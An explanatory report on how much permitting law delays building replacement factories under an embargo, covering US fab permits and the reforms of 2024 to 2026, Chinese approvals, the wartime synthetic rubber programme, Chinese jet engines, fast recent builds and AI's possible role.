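A government facing an embargo could change the law to eliminate much of the wait for permission to build a new factory, but builders would still have to pour concrete, install tools and tune the process. The time saved would therefore depend on how much of the current delay comes from legal requirements.

### American permits for a factory

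The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. A factory on private land may not need a review, but it can come under the act if the company takes federal money or needs a federal permit to fill a wetland. The longest kind of review ends in an environmental impact statement. Finishing the statement doesn't automatically grant or deny a permit (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

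The median impact statement completed in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cites an average of 4.5 years from the council's older data, but a few reviews lasting more than a decade raise that average. About 99 percent of federal reviews take a shorter form. For transport projects, the intermediate form averaged 9.6 months. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

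For chip plants, air permits have usually mattered more. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* names the Clean Air Act and hazardous waste rules as the main past sources of permit delay. State agencies handle much of the permitting, sometimes with comments from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and permits for a large fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Local governments control zoning. In Malta, New York, two town boards had to change their rules before GlobalFoundries could develop its site.

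Permits can also slow the ramp-up, because engineers tuning a process keep changing chemicals and equipment, and some changes need new approval. Intel's flexible air permit for a plant in Oregon let the company make any change as long as total emissions stayed below a limit. Intel made 150 to 200 changes under this permit and saved "hundreds of business days", according to VerWey. A state replacing an import would gain even more from such a permit, since an unfamiliar process needs more changes.

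### How much of the delay is law

VerWey compared about 635 new fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020. In the 2010s, American fabs took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Chinese fabs took 675 days and Taiwanese ones 642.

Lack of practice probably explains this gap better than permits do, though VerWey attributes part of it to permits. The figures count days from the start of construction, so they exclude the permits a company needs before breaking ground. American fabs also took only 665 days in the 1990s, when most of the same environmental laws already applied. The United States built 55 new fabs in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while China's count rose from 14 to 95. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* similarly finds that few American builders have the experience these projects require.

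Newer figures come from Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs. Including permits and design, a fab takes 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan, according to Semiconductor Digest. Exyte says American fabs take longer because permits are slow and builders don't work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. A large fab can hold 2,000 tools, which need an average of 50 connections each for power, gas, water and other supplies, so builders may have to make about 100,000 connections.

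These figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a government could save by changing the law. The table assumes that construction can't begin until a company has its permits, that an air permit takes 15 months, and that the company applies for all its permits at once.

| Situation | Wait for permits, in months | Construction to first production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full federal environmental review | 26 | 30 | 56 |
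| Air permit only | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Air permit in six months, an EPA goal | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| No wait for permits | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| No wait, and Taiwanese building speed | 0 | 21 | 21 |

Legal requirements take up about a third of the time in the ordinary case and almost half if the plant needs a full review. Waiving them would save less time than that, because companies use the wait to design the plant and order tools. The last row depends on experience and working hours, which a government can partly buy. According to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, equipment makes up over 80 percent of a fab's capital cost, so if night shifts raised construction costs by half, the whole project would cost only about 10 percent more.

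### Changes in American law since 2024

Congress first eased reviews for chip plants. The subsidies it approved in 2022 could have brought many new fabs under NEPA, because federal money can trigger a review. The *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024) exempted a subsidized project if work had begun by the end of 2024, if the aid was a loan or loan guarantee, or if other aid came to no more than 10 percent of the cost. The exemption doesn't apply if the plant needs a review for another reason, such as a wetland permit, and it doesn't cover magnet factories. Environmental groups say the exemption removed an important way to challenge an industry with a history of pollution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024).

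In May 2025 the Supreme Court limited what judges can demand of an environmental review. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, which regulators approved in 2021. An appeals court cancelled the approval in 2023, partly because the review didn't cover the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices ruled 8–0 that courts must defer substantially to agencies, and that an agency need not study separate projects upstream and downstream, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). They called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025). Even if a review is flawed, a court need not void the project's approval while the agency corrects it, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting”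 NEPA Decision*.

The White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations in April 2025 and left agencies to write their own. Since July 2025, a developer who pays 125 percent of the cost of a review has been entitled to an impact statement within a year, or a shorter assessment within 180 days, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*. The Interior Department's emergency procedures allow about 28 days for a full statement on energy and mineral projects on federal land. The department approved the reopening of a Utah uranium and vanadium mine after a review of less than 14 days.

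The broadest change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Opponents now have 150 days to challenge an environmental review in court, down from as many as six years. Only people who commented during the review can sue, and a court that finds a flaw can only send the review back for correction, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Such a lawsuit should therefore no longer stop construction. Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026) reports that the law also makes it harder for the government to revoke a permit. Investors might otherwise fear that the next administration would cancel their plant.

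Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so nobody can yet measure how much time the law saves. Some tribal groups and many environmental advocates opposed the law. Camacho (2026), in *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA*, criticizes its provisions on data centres and community input.

### State and local control

Federal reform doesn't remove state permits, zoning or state environmental review. The American memory chip maker Micron announced a very large fab near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026. It had to complete a joint federal and state review and get permission to fill wetlands, though a slump in memory chip prices had also given it less reason to hurry. In Peoria, Arizona, residents objected to the site chosen for a plant by Amkor, a chip packaging company. The company moved the project to another part of the city in 2025,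 almost two years after announcing it.

A determined federal government could override much of this. It can build on its own land, where local zoning usually doesn't apply, and Congress can pass laws that displace state rules. Border barriers are a strong precedent. Since 2005 the Secretary of Homeland Security has been able to waive any legal requirement that would delay building them, and courts can hear only constitutional objections. A similar power for factories would remove most of the legal delay, but also protections that people near the plants may need. Early chipmakers left solvents in Silicon Valley's groundwater, and the cleanup has lasted for decades.

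The US government already has the legal power to move a plant to the front of the queue for equipment. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order firms to fill defence contracts before other work.

### AI in permitting

Much of a review consists of reading and writing, which AI can speed up. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built PermitAI, a set of tools based on tens of thousands of old review documents, to help officials find earlier studies and sort public comments. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft began developing a system that drafts the engineering and safety reports for nuclear licences. Officials still check the drafts and make the decisions.

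AI can't shorten a legal comment period or a year of air measurements. It also makes objections easier to write. A small residents' group could use it to find weak points throughout an environmental impact statement of several thousand pages, and the agency would have to respond. If both sides have good AI, drafting will take much less time, but disputes over where to put a plant may last about as long as before.

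Faster research would make slow permits more likely to delay construction. Suppose a company applies for a 15-month air permit on the first day of research and plans to start building as soon as the research is finished. If research takes 18 months, as in the worked timeline, the permit causes no delay. If AI cuts research to six months, the builders have to wait another nine months for the permit. The company could apply that early only if it already knew roughly what the plant would emit.

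### China's permits

Chinese factories also need environmental approval, but officials must decide within 60 days of accepting a full report, and courts rarely stop a project that the government wants. Local governments control industrial land and compete for investment. According to VerWey, the chip company Tsinghua Unigroup paid 240 yuan per square metre for land in Chengdu, when industrial land in similar cities averaged 724 yuan.

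Public opposition sometimes stops a project. In 2012 the city of Shifang, in Sichuan province, cancelled a large copper and molybdenum plant after several days of protests. Easy approval can also lead to waste. Wuhan Hongxin, a company with no record in chipmaking, won local support for a project worth more than 100 billion yuan. The project collapsed in 2020 without producing chips.

China has less to gain than the United States from waiving its rules. Chinese fabs took about as long to build as Taiwan's in the 2010s, and China could not get the lithography machines it lacks by changing its laws.

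### American synthetic rubber, 1942 to 1945

The American synthetic rubber programme is the best-known emergency replacement of an import. The United States used about 775,000 tons of natural rubber in 1941 and got over 90 percent of its supply from South-East Asia. Japan conquered most of the producing region between December 1941 and March 1942.

A committee under the financier Bernard Baruch calculated how much synthetic rubber the United States would need by the end of 1943. In July 1942 the country had 578,000 tons of natural rubber and expected to import another 53,000 over the next 18 months. Essential needs for that period came to 842,000 tons, even with no new tyres for private cars, so the remaining 211,000 tons had to be synthetic.

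German chemists at IG Farben had created the synthetic rubber Buna-S from butadiene and styrene around 1930, so American chemists did not have to invent it. Standard Oil of New Jersey acquired the American patents in 1939, but IG Farben withheld much of its manufacturing know-how. American tyre makers had done their own research, however, and by 1940 Goodrich was selling tyres made partly of synthetic rubber. Dow Chemical already made styrene commercially. The country still lacked large-scale production, above all of butadiene.

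The government had also begun before the emergency, setting up the Rubber Reserve Company in June 1940 to build a stockpile and ordering four small synthetic rubber plants in May 1941. Twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil and the four largest tyre makers agreed to share their patents and technical information. In March 1942 they settled on a common recipe, which became known as GR-S, and Firestone produced the first bale the following month.

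The government then paid about $700 million for 51 plants and hired private companies to run them. Engineers reused a standard design for a unit that could make 30,000 tons of rubber a year instead of designing each plant from scratch. A large plant at Institute, West Virginia, produced its first rubber in March 1943, about a year after work began there.

| Year | All synthetic rubber, in tons | GR-S, in tons |
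|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,400 | 200 |
| 1942 | 22,400 | 3,700 |
| 1943 | 232,000 | 182,000 |
| 1944 | 763,000 | 670,000 |
| 1945 | 820,000 | 719,000 |

Output in 1943 was just enough to fill the gap that Baruch's committee had found, and output in 1944 almost matched the country's prewar use of natural rubber. The programme therefore took about three years from the loss of supply, or four and a half from the first stockpiling. Output of GR-S grew almost fiftyfold in 1943, once the large plants opened. Until then, the country relied on its stockpile and on conservation. The government rationed petrol nationwide from December 1942, even where it was plentiful, to reduce driving and tyre wear.

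Domestic raw materials made much of this speed possible. Engineers could make butadiene from petroleum or grain alcohol, and the country had plenty of both. Petroleum plants made it much more cheaply, but they competed with aviation fuel production for equipment. Alcohol plants were ready sooner and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944. The government could choose the faster method because price hardly mattered.

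The United States also accepted an inferior synthetic rubber. GR-S ran hotter than natural rubber, so heavy truck tyres still needed some natural rubber. The country drew this from its stockpile and the few sources it could still reach, such as Ceylon and Liberia. The programme removed Japan's hold over American industry without fully replacing natural rubber.

None of these plants needed an environmental impact statement, and the government gave them priority over most civilian work. Three years is therefore a useful measure of how long a large programme took at that time with very little legal delay. The case is favourable because the chemistry was known and chemical companies could order most of the equipment from domestic suppliers.

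### Chinese jet engines

China's effort to build fighter engines took about ten times as long. China had already begun work on the WS-10, an engine for its next generation of fighters, when Western governments stopped selling it arms in 1989. Its engineers could study Russian engines and had reportedly learned from the core of a Western airliner engine. The WS-10 entered service in the late 2000s, but the early engines were unreliable. China kept buying Russian engines for its single-engine J-10 fighters until about 2020, more than thirty years after the project began.

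The hottest turbine blades were one of the main obstacles. The gas around them is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so each blade needs narrow internal channels for cooling air. Manufacturers cast the best blades as single crystals, because the boundaries between crystals in ordinary metal weaken under heat and stress. A small casting error may not cause a crack until the blade has run for hundreds of hours.

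More money did not quickly give China its own airliner engine. In 2016 China merged its main engine makers into a company with 50 billion yuan of capital, yet its C919 airliner still flew with engines from CFM, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. The United States suspended exports of these engines in May 2025 and resumed them in July. China's own engine for the plane was still in testing.

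China's engine programme doesn't show how fast a state could move under wartime urgency, because Russia kept selling it engines for most of the period and China wanted its own engines to last many hundreds of hours. Germany, under much greater pressure in 1944 and 1945, built thousands of jet engines that lasted only 10 to 25 hours. A state willing to accept such short-lived engines could move much faster, but no airline could use them.

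### The fastest recent builds

Modern builders can work quickly when they already have the process and the equipment. Tesla started construction of its Shanghai car plant in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. Tesla's often-quoted figure of 168 days counts working days from the first permits to a finished plant. The city provided land and quick approvals, and state banks provided loans. But Tesla was copying a production line that it already ran in California, and it bought robots and presses from established makers. At first, only about 30 percent of the parts came from China.

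In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It installed 100,000 Nvidia processors in a former appliance factory and doubled the number in another 92 days. The processors came from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, and the servers from established suppliers such as Dell and Supermicro.

Colossus also shows how a company can gain time by not waiting for permits. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines and ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need them. The county approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025, about a year after the data centre started up. Residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution.

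Similarly, Germany built its gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven in about 200 days, but it could hire a specialized ship that already had the difficult equipment on board. All these builders saved time on site work, but none had to create the machines installed there.

### What AI could add

| Case | Time | Process at the start | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | about 3 years | known, and working on a small scale | mostly from domestic makers |
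| Tesla Shanghai | about 1 year | already running in California | from established suppliers |
| Colossus | 122 days | known | chips from Taiwan, portable turbines |
| WS-10 fighter engine | over 30 years to replace most Russian engines | not mastered | often had to be developed first |

The fast programmes had a known process, equipment they could obtain, and an owner who cared more about time than money. AI could help most with the process. In 1941 American chemists had the patents for Buna-S but not all of IG Farben's know-how, and they filled the gap with their own experiments. AI systems could probably fill a similar gap faster today, especially for a chemical that engineers can test in small batches. AI could also adapt a standard plant design to many sites at once, and robots could keep construction going at night.

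Equipment production is harder to speed up if a country has to develop the machine first. AI could have ruled out many bad designs for Chinese turbine blades, but engineers would still have had to run the engines for hundreds of hours, take them apart and cast new blades. They could, however, have tested many engines at the same time.

AI can't make rival companies share what they know. The US government could bring Standard Oil and the tyre makers together because they were American firms that depended on its goodwill and contracts. Patents are a minor obstacle, since American law already lets the government use any patented invention and pay for it afterwards, but that law doesn't cover a foreign supplier's unpublished know-how.

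Urgency would probably come with the embargo, as it did in 1941, but the rubber programme suggests that a government should order its first plants before then. Its four small plants could supply only a tiny share of the country's needs, but they gave the companies experience with a process they soon had to repeat on a huge scale. American magnet makers are in a similar position today, with a working process and a few plants to copy. China's EUV programme looks more like its jet engine programme, because China still has to develop the most difficult parts.
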